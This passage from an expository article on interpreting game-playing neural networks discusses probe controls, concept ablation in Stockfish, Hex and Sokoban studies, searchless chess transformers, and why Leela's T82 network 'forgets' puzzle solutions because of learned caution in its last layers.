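One possible probe detects only who has more material. It predicts that this player will win, and it guesses when material is level. Another probe detects a real evaluation of the position. With invented but plausible figures for the second probe, they might score as follows:

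| Test positions | Number | Material probe | Evaluation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player with more material wins | 720 | 100% | 95% |
| The player with less material wins | 80 | 0% | 65% |
| Material is level | 200 | 50% | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 88.6% |

A researcher who saw only the 82% could easily conclude that the layer encodes the chance of winning. The 280 positions in which material is level or misleading show that the probe tracks material instead. In the knight sacrifice from the look-ahead experiments, for example, if material was level beforehand, White is a knight down after Black's capture and gives checkmate on the next move, but the material probe predicts that White will lose.

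A stricter test compares two positions with the same pieces. Moving a black piece to h6 blocks the mate without changing the material. The material probe must give the same output for both positions, while a probe for the chance of winning should give different ones.

This confound is realistic because material matters a great deal in chess. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied the small neural network that Stockfish has used to evaluate positions since version 12. They compared its output with 13 terms from Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation. Material explained more than twice as much of the variation in the output as any other term.

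### What the controls rule out

Running the same probe on the raw board shows how well it predicts a concept without the network. In the 2023 study, every hand-written concept was easier to predict after the first hidden layer of Stockfish's network than from the input, but the gains differed widely. The probe's score rose more than fourfold for "winnable", a term that lowers the evaluation in endings that are hard to win, and hardly rose for space. This comparison shows that the network has made a concept easier to read, though the result depends on the kind of probe, as it did for material difference in AlphaZero.

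Another baseline is a network with random parameters. Belinkov notes that probes often extract a good deal of information even from such networks. If a probe does much better on the trained network, the difference must come from training. For T82, the probe scored 92% on the trained network and 15% on the random one.

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They studied probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, using the activations of a language model. In the control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe can only memorise it. They call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

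$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It did as well as the linear probe on the real task, but it could have memorised nearly everything. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode a concept best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the model's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). A plot of accuracy by depth, such as those for AlphaZero, could therefore be misleading.

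Control tasks are harder to design for chess than for language. The same word appears in many sentences, but most chess positions never recur, so a probe has little to memorise that would help with new ones. McGrath and colleagues' probes scored zero on a random-number control, but no probe could have predicted a number drawn at random for a new position, whatever the network encoded.

Shuffling the results across all 1,000 positions in the example has a similar problem. A probe trained on the shuffled results scores about 50%, so the material probe appears to pass with a selectivity of 32 points. A better control shuffles the results only among positions with the same material balance, which keeps the link between material and winning but breaks all others. A probe trained on these results can still reach 82% but no more, so the material probe's selectivity falls to zero and the evaluation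 probe's to 6.6 points. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of control to language models, where a state's position in the chain of reasoning partly predicts the quantity of interest.

Balanced data prevents a probe from scoring well by always giving the same answer. If only 1% of positions contain a threatened mate, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 99% of the time. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as McGrath and colleagues used, it would be right half the time. But data that is balanced for the concept may still be unbalanced for something correlated with it. In the example, the player to move wins exactly half the games, and the material probe still scores 82%.

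A value probe that passed all these controls would show that training made the likely result of the game easy to read from the activations, and that the probe was not just picking up the material count. It would not show that the policy head uses this information.

### Probes and playing strength in Stockfish's network

One way to find out how much a concept matters is to train a network without it and see how much worse it plays. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, did this with a later version of Stockfish's network. For each of six concepts, they removed every position that contained it from the training data and trained a new network from scratch. Each new network played 9,000 games against the regular one. They measured the loss in playing strength in Elo points. A loss of 31.6 points means scoring 45.5% instead of 50%.

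| Concept removed from the training data | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was meant to be useless, and the loss of 1.8 points is within the margin of error.

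Probe accuracy was a rough guide to these losses. It was highest for the queen and lowest for the dark-squared pawns. But the probes predicted the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, even though leaving out the bishop pair reduced strength more than twice as much.

Pálsson and Björnsson also asked which way of scoring a probe agrees best with the Elo losses. They tried three kinds of probe and three scores: plain accuracy, the gain over an untrained network, and the gain over the network trained without the concept. The table shows how each correlates with the Elo losses.

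| Probe | Plain accuracy | Gain over untrained network | Gain over network trained without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Subtracting the probe's score on an untrained network didn't help. That control shows what training added, and training can add things that hardly matter. Comparing with the network trained without the concept worked much better, although the correlations are imprecise because there were only six concepts.

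That comparison also gives a clear example of a network encoding a concept that isn't important. When the network's training data contained no examples of a concept, probe accuracy fell noticeably for the queen and the bishop pair but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. So a probe could detect a knight-pair advantage about as well in a network that had never trained on one as in a network that had. Presumably the network passes on information about which pieces are on the board, and the probe can combine it.

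Removing training positions may also remove other useful lessons, and the drop in playing strength measures how much the examples helped during training, not how the finished network uses the concept in a given position. Stockfish's network only evaluates positions and has no policy head, so anything that affects its output can affect which move the search chooses. In AlphaZero and Leela, a concept could matter to the value head but not to the policy head.

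Both studies also show how a probe can miss something. In the earlier one, probes predicted Stockfish's king-safety formula poorly, and the formula explained little of the network's output. But in positions where the old and new evaluations disagreed, the network's evaluation of attacks on the king was often more realistic, so it seems to assess king safety differently from the formula. In the later study, the researchers trained a separate network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and reconstruct it, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting from those numbers whether White had a queen, although the reconstructed board showed that the information was there. A neural-network probe detected the queen much more accurately.

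Pálsson and Björnsson therefore recommend more complex probes, while Hewitt and Liang's results are a reason for caution about them. A more complex probe is better at finding information that is encoded in a complicated way, but it is also more likely to compute the answer itself. A researcher can use both simple and complex probes, along with the controls, but neither kind of probe shows what the network does with the information.

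### Encoding and use in Hex

Another approach is to put the network in positions where it loses if it ignores the concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* with an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling the cells of a board made of hexagons. One tries to connect the top to the bottom, and the other tries to connect the left side to the right. A basic concept is the bridge, in which a player's two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

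For each of nine concepts, the researchers generated 2,500 boards to probe the network. Boards without the concept had the same number of pieces as boards with it, but the pieces that would have formed the pattern were scattered. To measure selectivity, the researchers moved the contents of every cell to another cell, using the same rearrangement for every board. This keeps all the information about the position but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. If a probe recognises bridges equally well from the network's activations on scrambled boards, it has probably learned to detect them itself rather than relying on the network to do so.

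The team then ran behavioural tests at 21 points in training, with 100 boards per concept. They tested both the policy head alone and the program with its external search. In a bridge test, both players are one connection from winning, and the opponent attacks the bridge. The program wins if it makes the right reply and loses otherwise.

By the end of training, the program encoded all seven concepts that help to form or block a connection, and it used them to win. Its play began to improve about halfway through training, and probe accuracy usually began to rise only afterward. The search also passed the tests earlier than the policy head did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network picks them up as it learns to copy the search. This supports the simpler explanation of why AlphaZero's evaluation of chess positions and its opening moves matured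 at about the same time.

The program could thus act on a concept before a linear probe could detect it. Search can explain this, because the test positions were a few moves from the end and the right reply could be found by calculation. The order was reversed for ladders, which are sequences of forced moves along an edge of the board. Probes detected ladders early, but they did nearly as well on scrambled boards, so their success was weak evidence about the network.

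The other two concepts concern moves to avoid. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already. Probes were less accurate on these concepts, and at the end of training the program still filled such cells in 25% of the tests. It may not detect them, or it may detect them but fill them anyway. Its training doesn't reward a quick win, and a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided. For this reason, the researchers designed the other tests so that a wrong move would lose.

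Probes worked best in the last layers for concepts that could decide the game at once, and in the middle layers for concepts that would only help later. This could be because the last layers contain what the policy head needs for the present move, or because a concept connected to both edges takes more layers to recognise.

The tests do not show that the program uses the concepts the probes found. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a general rule to block any chain about to win would pass all seven tests of the helpful concepts. They also did not check whether the network plays the wrong move on the boards where it fails to encode the concept, and they did not alter its activations.

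### Changing what the probe found

Experiments that alter the activations have found large gaps between what a probe can read and what a network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether a language model represents a statement as true. They compared the features with the most weight in the probe with the features that most affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the features were in both groups. Removing shared features changed the model's true-or-false answers in 13% to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

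The mismatch can also depend on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, the probe could read the count easily, but changing those activations had no effect. The last layer of Leela could show the same mismatch, because the policy head scores a move using only its starting and landing squares. An estimate stored on any other square in that layer cannot affect the move's score, however well a probe reads it.

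The clearest success in a game comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. Each probe also gave a direction in the activations for each possible answer, such as "enter from the left" or "never enter". The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added these directions to the activations at particular squares to make the agent plan the long route.

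| Intervention | Success with probe directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way round | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way round | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Success meant that the agent solved the level by the chosen route, so disrupting its play was not enough. Jenner's similar attempt with T82 was less successful. But the Sokoban directions represent where the agent will go rather than how good the route is, so they show that its plan steers its actions but not that it chooses the plan by estimating success.

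### What a value probe would have to show

A value probe in chess or Go should beat the same kind of probe trained on the raw board and on an untrained network's activations. It should also work where the obvious cues don't help predict the winner. In chess, this means positions with level material and positions in which the player with less material wins. In Go, the obvious cue is the lead in points. A two-point lead means little early in the game but almost guarantees a win at the end, so the test should include positions with the same lead at different stages.

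Even a perfect score on those positions would show only that the network encodes a value for the position as a whole. To test whether it also encodes a value for each move, a researcher could play every legal move, record the value head's output for each resulting position, and train a probe to predict these outputs from the activations before the move. This introduces a new confound, because moves with a high probability from the policy head tend to be good. The probe could succeed by using information about that probability rather than an estimate of the move's result. The test should therefore compare moves that have about equal probabilities but lead to different values. The control is to shuffle the values among these moves, as with the results of positions with equal material.

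The last step is to change the estimate for one move. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) say such an experiment should fully change the target property and leave other properties alone. They check both requirements with additional probes trained on separate data. In their tests on a language model, switching a property to a different value was far more reliable than erasing it, though no method worked well in every layer. In a chess network, it would therefore be better to lower a move's estimate from +0.40 to 0 than to try to delete the concept of winning, and to check with separate probes that the encoded material and threats have not changed.

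The researcher should also predict the size of the effect in advance, as is possible for the comparing network. For a real network, this requires estimating from other positions how a move's log-odds depend on its predicted result, and the relation may not be linear. Random changes of the same size should have a much smaller effect. Raising the estimate for a rejected move should also make the network choose it. This is stronger evidence than a good move becoming less likely, because almost any large disturbance can cause that, but few would make the network switch to one particular alternative.

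## What play looks like when predicted win probability picks the move

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, describes chess programs that choose every move by predicted chance of winning. The Google DeepMind team built them to find out how closely a network can reproduce Stockfish's judgement without an external search. Because the selection rule is known without looking inside the network, these programs are a clear comparison for recognising other networks that play to win.

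### Three networks that learned from Stockfish

The researchers took 10 million human games from Lichess. They gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to evaluate each position, and the same again for every legal move in it. This produced about 530 million evaluated positions and 15.3 billion evaluated moves. Stockfish measures an advantage $c$ in hundredths of a pawn, which the team converted into a percentage chance of winning:

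$$\text{win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An advantage of two pawns becomes 68%, and one of ten pawns becomes 98%. Every forced mate counts as 100%, however long it takes.

The team then trained transformers to predict three different things, each with its own rule for choosing a move:

| Network | What it predicts | How the program plays |
|---|---|---|
| Move-value | The chance of winning after a given move, $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ | Runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest $\hat{Q}$ |
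| Position-value | The chance of winning for the player to move, $\hat{V}(s)$ | Makes each legal move in turn, runs the network on the new position, and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest $\hat{V}$ |
| Move-copying | The probability that Stockfish prefers a given move, $P(a \mid s)$ | Runs the network once and plays the most probable move |

The move-value program passes all three tests for a win-probability objective by construction. Its estimate is the network's output, each move has its own estimate, and changing an estimate changes the choice in a way anyone can calculate. But a loop outside the network compares the estimates, and the network may well use heuristics to produce each one.

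The largest move-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. One explanation from Ruoss and colleagues is that humans resign lost games, so the program doesn't have to finish them.

### Equal games and equal examples

The researchers compared the three kinds of network by training small versions with 9 million parameters and having them play each other. The ratings below are relative to the move-copying network. The last two columns are for networks trained on a million games.

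| Network | Elo, equal games | Elo, equal examples | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move-value | +492 | +252 | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| Position-value | +257 | +264 | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Move-copying | 0 | 0 | 65.7% | 56.7% |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games give the move-value network about 30 times as many examples as the position-value network. When each network learned from 40 million examples, the move-value network no longer played better than the position-value network. But it played as well without receiving the board after the move, which the position-value network does receive. A transformer can therefore compute a value for a particular move in one forward pass, at least when it is trained to do so and given the move as input.

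The move-copying network stayed about 250 points behind, which corresponds to scoring roughly 19% against either of the others. Ruoss and colleagues think the training data, rather than the choice by value, explains most of the gap, because Stockfish's top move alone doesn't show how good the other moves are. They suspect that training on a full set of move probabilities would largely close the gap. Leela's policy head learns from such probabilities, which come from the visit counts of a search.

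### When every move wins

The move-value program has a weakness in won positions. By the formula above, falling from five pawns ahead to level lowers the win probability by 36 percentage points, while falling from twenty pawns ahead to fifteen lowers it by only 0.3. The network also predicts values in 128 bins, and the top bin holds everything above 99.2%, including any advantage of more than about 13 pawns and every forced mate.

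In a game against a human rated 2145, the 9-million-parameter version could have forced mate in three with a knight check. It gave a different knight check instead, which led to mate in five. The slower mate would do no harm if the program played that line out, but it starts afresh on every turn, so it may switch to another winning line on the next move and again on the one after.

Suppose White has these options, with invented numbers:

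| Move | Stockfish's value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Check that starts a mate in three | 100% | 99.5% |
| Check that starts a mate in five | 100% | 99.6% |
| King move that achieves nothing | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The estimates are accurate to within half a percentage point, which would easily separate a 50% move from a 42% move in a level position. Here the small errors determine which move the program picks, and it moves its king. If this continues for 40 moves, each with a 0.5% risk of a blunder that gives up the win, the program fails to win about 18% of the time. The estimates leave out this risk because Stockfish's values assume much better play afterward.

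Ruoss and colleagues report that their program sometimes drew or even lost such games. As a workaround, when the five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

Leela once had a related problem, even with its external search. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes a version that could look up whether an endgame with few pieces was theoretically won, but not how far away the win was. From a position with a 99% chance of winning, it would give away material to reach one that the database listed as won, because it scored that position as 100%. That score assumed perfect play, but Leela had to play the position unaided and sometimes failed to win.

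### Would a policy head drift too?

Because Leela's policy head copies visit counts, its behaviour in won positions should depend on how the search divides its visits among winning moves. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the share of visits $\bar{\pi}$ that AlphaZero's search gives to a move is approximately

$$\bar{\pi}(a)=\frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)}$$

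where $P$ is the probability from the policy head and $Q$ is the search's average value for the move. The number $\lambda$ shrinks as the search gets longer, and $\alpha$ makes the shares add up to 1. If all moves have the same $Q$, the denominators are equal and the visits simply reproduce the policy head's own probabilities. Training on those visits then teaches the policy head nothing about which winning move to prefer.

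For example, suppose the policy head gives a mating move 20% and the only alternative 80%. The mate has $Q = +1$, and the search runs 800 simulations with $c_{\text{puct}} = 2$. The formula gives these results:

| Value of the alternative | Share of visits for the mating move |
|---|---|
| +1.00 (certain win) | 20% |
| +0.98 (almost certain win) | 25% |
| 0 (draw) | 94% |

A policy head trained to match the search should also be somewhat prone to delaying wins, because the search strongly corrects a move that gives away the win but barely corrects one that delays it. However, small corrections can add up over a long training run, and the policy head may carry over a preference for mate from positions where nothing else wins.

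The Leela developers also tackled the problem directly by adding an output that predicts how many moves remain in the game, so that the search could take shorter routes to a win and do less "shuffling" (Leela Chess Zero, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). They hoped that training games played this way would also teach the network to shuffle less. If a recent Leela policy head finishes games quickly, this training may be part of the reason.

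There is little direct evidence on how policy heads behave in such positions. One example, chosen as an illustration in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), is a rook-and-knight endgame in which exactly one of White's 24 legal moves gives mate. BT4's value head predicts an almost certain win. Its policy head gives the mate 68.7% and a check that doesn't mate 26.6%. If the check also wins almost certainly, say with a predicted result of +0.98, the comparing network from the earlier example would split its probability between the two moves about 52 to 48. BT4's policy head favours the mate more strongly than that, which suggests that something besides the predicted result raises the mate's probability, unless the policy head greatly exaggerates small differences in predicted result.

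BT4's near-perfect score on mate-in-one puzzles is less informative than it looks, because most of the puzzles have only one winning move. Simple endgames are a better test. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared an older Leela network with databases of perfect play. The network's policy head alone made no mistakes in 20,743 positions with king and queen against king, or in 24,692 with king and rook against king. With queen against rook, it made a mistake in about one position in 400. But the study counted any move that kept the win as correct, however slow, and left delayed wins for later work. Counting the delays would show whether the policy head moves closer to mate or just keeps the win.

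### Policy play and value play in the same network

Unlike DeepMind's networks, a single Leela network can play by policy or by value. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) compared the two methods on Lichess puzzles rated 2200 to 2800. Value play followed the same rule as the position-value program. A network got credit for a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution.

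Value play was typically about 150 Elo points stronger than policy play on puzzles. The newest Leela networks clearly beat DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network when both played by value. BT4's policy head, using one forward pass per move, also solved more of the puzzles than DeepMind's network did by comparing values.

Later studies also measured playing strength. The ratings below come from three tournaments and are roughly comparable, because each tournament set the rating of DeepMind's largest network at 2299.

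| Network | Source | Policy play: Elo, puzzles | Value play: Elo, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Ruoss and colleagues | 1777, 56.1% | 1992, 82.0% |
| Leela T82 | Ruoss and colleagues | 2292, 88.6% | 2418, 95.9% |
| Leela, convolutional | Monroe and colleagues | 2096, 82.1% | 2168, 92.5% |
| Leela-type transformer, 243 million parameters | Monroe and Chalmers | 2347, 93.5% | 2385, 97.6% |
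| Leela transformer, 191 million parameters | Monroe and colleagues | 2374, 93.5% | 2466, 97.2% |

Value play is stronger in every row, by between 38 and 215 points. Monroe and Chalmers describe value play as a search of depth one, since the network evaluates the board after each possible move. The advantage therefore doesn't show that the value head contains information that the policy head doesn't use.

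### Why errors are more revealing than strength

T82's policy head is rated 2292, practically the same as DeepMind's largest network at 2299. DeepMind's program picks every move by its predicted chance of winning, but how T82's policy head chooses is an open question, and the ratings don't reflect this difference. The newest network in the table plays better using its policy head alone than DeepMind's largest network does by comparing values.

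Puzzle scores are no better as a guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues retrained BT4's policy on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, close to the scores for value play in the table, but its playing strength fell by 258 points.

The small move-copying network agreed with Stockfish's choice almost as often as the position-value network did (56.7% against 58.5%) but was 257 points weaker, which suggests that its mistakes were worse. When a player that chooses by predicted win probability misses the best move, it tends to pick another of similar value, unless it has misjudged the position.

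A value player chooses a bad move only if it overrates that move relative to a better one, so the error appears in its value estimates. In one game, Ruoss and colleagues' program gave up a rook for a knight and rated Black's position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. One move later, the program's estimate agreed with Stockfish's. A network that chooses moves by rules could make the same capture even if its value head correctly rated the resulting position as worse.

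Carelessness in won positions is another sign that a player picks moves by predicted win probability. Such a player should guard a loose rook when the game is close but have little reason to when it is twenty pawns ahead, much as Go programs play slack moves when they have a safe lead. A rule to protect rooks would apply in both cases. However, a policy head could also learn this carelessness by copying a search that rated winning moves about equally, so carelessness alone would not prove that the policy head compares outcomes.

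The overrated moves are harder to explain by copying. T82 learned from searches guided by an earlier network, so its value head may misevaluate some positions that the earlier network evaluated correctly. If T82's policy head makes errors in just those positions, that would suggest it shares the value head's estimate.

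## Does Leela's move choice follow its own estimate of winning?

If T82's policy head picks moves by their expected result, its mistakes should match mistakes in the network's estimates of who will win. Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of positions that allow this comparison. In 97.0% of them, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy head's preferred move. But it makes those two estimates in separate forward passes, each on the board after the move, so neither is available in the pass that chooses the move. In that pass, the value head mostly doesn't predict a win.

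The first version of the study, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, appeared in August 2025 and described how T82's preferred move changes from layer to layer. The researchers have since added experiments on look-ahead, cautious play, the value head and external search.

### Reading a move from every layer

The study relies on the logit lens, which researchers first used on language models. It feeds the activations from a middle layer to the network's output stage as if they came from the last layer. This works because each layer adds its output to the activations it receives rather than replacing them, so activations at different depths have a similar format. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* applies the logit lens to a Maia-3 network. Sandmann and colleagues also used it for the layer-by-layer readings of T82's moves described earlier, setting the contributions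 of all later layers to zero.

T82 rescales its activations after every addition, which complicates the method. The researchers kept the scaling factors of the later layers but removed their constant offsets. This choice matters little, since keeping the offsets changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. An alternative, training a separate decoder for each layer, would tend to hide any disagreement between a middle layer and the network's final output, because such decoders learn to reproduce that output.

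Play improves unevenly with depth. T82's layers are numbered 0 to 14. In a tournament between the policies from different depths, the policy reached a rating of 609 after layer 0, 1117 after layer 11, and 1670 after layer 13. The full network reached 2268, so about half of its rating comes from the last three layers. The network's ranking of legal moves also changes late. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the ranking at middle layers had little in common with the final one until about layer 12.

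### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

Sometimes the correct move ranks first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call such a position a forgotten puzzle. They searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for difficult ones, in which the weak network Little Demon 2 gave the first move less than 5% probability and the opponent's reply more than 70%. T82 also had to give each later move of the solution more than 50% when its position was reached, which shows that it can play the rest of the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. A similar selection gave 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves.

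Forgotten puzzles are less common in a general set of 10,000 puzzles. T82 solves 88.6% of that set, and the published percentages imply that roughly 450 of the 1,100 or so it fails are forgotten. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes and generations.

In the main example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate. Every other legal move leaves Black more than four pawns behind.

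| Policy after | Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The capture already leads after layer 0, when the network has hardly begun to process the position. Two other queen captures with check have 24% and 15% at that point, so the early layers probably favour captures of this kind. A correct move at a middle layer is therefore not evidence that the network has found the mate. The change at layer 12 is better evidence, because the winning capture rises to 88.3% while its main alternative, another queen capture, falls from 23.3% to 3.3%. Layer 12 contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information about future moves back to the present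 one.

### Does the network still look ahead?

One explanation for forgotten puzzles is that the look-ahead mechanism fails on them. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running Jenner and colleagues' earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. As in solved puzzles, patching the 3rd move's landing square had an unusually large effect on the correct move. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, patching that square lowered the correct move's log-odds more than 95% of patches to random squares did.

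L12H12 also works much as before. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, zeroing its weight from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's has a larger effect than zeroing its other 4,095 together. In the example, zeroing this weight lowers the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Two of the other heads described in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, L12H17 and L13H3, behave similarly, while L11H10 and L11H13 have no visible effect. A probe can find the 3rd move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

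So the mechanism still runs, but it is harder to show that it puts the correct move first at a middle layer. The researchers looked at 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the other 4,095 weights instead. Zeroing the matching weight in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes, but in many puzzles the middle layers may still prefer the correct move for a shallower reason.

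The correct move also loses first place at different layers in different puzzles. It still ranks first after layer 13 in only 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, and in the rest it has already lost first place by then.

### A preference for cautious moves

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the final output favors a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to "safety priors", a learned preference for cautious moves.

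To measure caution, they used Stockfish 8's hand-written terms again, but without probes. For each layer they asked how much the moves it favours would change a concept on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the policy after layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $c(s)$ is the concept's value before the move, and $c(s_m)$ is its value after the move. Suppose the policy after some layer gives 60% to a quiet move that improves the player's king safety by 0.20 pawns, and 40% to an attacking move that worsens it by 0.10. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08 pawns.

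On 10,000 positions from games between computer programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift also occurs in ordinary positions, where caution is often right. The last layer makes T82 much stronger overall. The policy after layer 13 ranks the correct move first in only 76.7% of the solved puzzles.

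### Turning the caution down

To find out whether caution causes the forgetting, the researchers steered the activations. For each concept and layer, they computed the direction in which a small change would most increase the final policy's preference for that concept. They averaged this direction over 10,000 game positions and all 64 squares, then added a multiple of it to every square:

$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell=\mathbf{h}_\ell+\alpha\,\bar n_\ell\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{c,\ell}$$

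The vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{c,\ell}$ has length 1, $\bar n_\ell$ is the average length of a square's activations at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The best setting used the concept of opponent threats at layer 13 with $\alpha=-0.5$, which makes the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This is a fairly large change, since the added vector is half as long as the average activation.

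With this steering setting, T82 solved 519 more of the 10,000 general puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before, which raised its score from 88.6% to 92.5%. The researchers had chosen the setting on these puzzles, so they also tested it on the separate set of forgotten puzzles. After they removed 53 puzzles that appeared in both sets, steering recovered 71.7% of the remaining 8,595.

Several controls make it unlikely that any large disturbance would have done the same:

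- Fifty random directions, with their strengths chosen in the same way, gave much smaller gains.
- The researchers split the general puzzles in half 200 times, chose the concept, layer and strength on one half and tested them on the other. The average score was 92.3%, and every split selected one of the four concepts related to threats and king safety.
- A concept might work merely because it goes along with captures or checks. Concepts that separate such moves more clearly do steer somewhat better, but three of the four safety concepts worked clearly better than this link would predict. The player's own king safety was only slightly better than predicted.

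Steering at layer 2 is almost as effective, and it apparently works mostly by weakening what the last layer does. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this early steering recovered, about three quarters of the correct move's gain in log-odds appeared only in the last layer. The result therefore seems compatible with the network changing its choice of move late.

These results are good evidence that caution contributes to the forgetting. It is less clear how much of the 71.7% comes from restoring solutions that the network had computed, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that T82 had not solved at any layer. Puzzles reward aggression, and less caution might well make T82 play worse in games, just as retraining on puzzles weakened BT4's play.

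Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests only on T82, although other Leela networks forget puzzles too. Their concepts come from Stockfish's programmers and measure only the position one move later, so T82 may represent caution differently. They have not found the mechanism in the last layers that lowers the correct move. The missed mate in BT4, where an irrelevant pawn changed the choice of move, may be a related failure, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes it.

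### The value head before and after the move

Caution could affect the choice of move in two ways. It might lower a sacrifice's score directly, regardless of the predicted continuation. Or it might lower an estimate of the game's result after the sacrifice, which the policy head might then use. The value head is the obvious place to look for the difference, as long as we keep track of which position it is evaluating.

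| Position given to the network | Forgotten puzzles: win | Draw | Loss | Solved puzzles: win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle itself | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 63.0% |
| After the solution's first move | 75.6% | | | 88.6% |

In the main example, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning at the puzzle position. This estimate rises to 99.8% after the queen capture but falls to 0.3% after the quiet queen move to c8, which T82 prefers.

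The network produces the high estimates only when it is run on the position after the move. That position is easier to evaluate because the sacrifice has already been played, so the network doesn't have to select it, and the winning line is one move shorter. At the puzzle position, where the policy head has to select the move, both heads on average miss the win.

Researchers had found disagreements between policy and value in smaller games. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) studied AlphaZero on two versions of tic-tac-toe and on Connect Four, all of which computers have solved completely. It compares the policy head's probabilities $\pi_p$ with a second set, $\pi_v$, that takes the value estimates into account. The measure is

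$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p\,\|\,\pi_v)=\sum_a \pi_p(a)\log\frac{\pi_p(a)}{\pi_v(a)}$$

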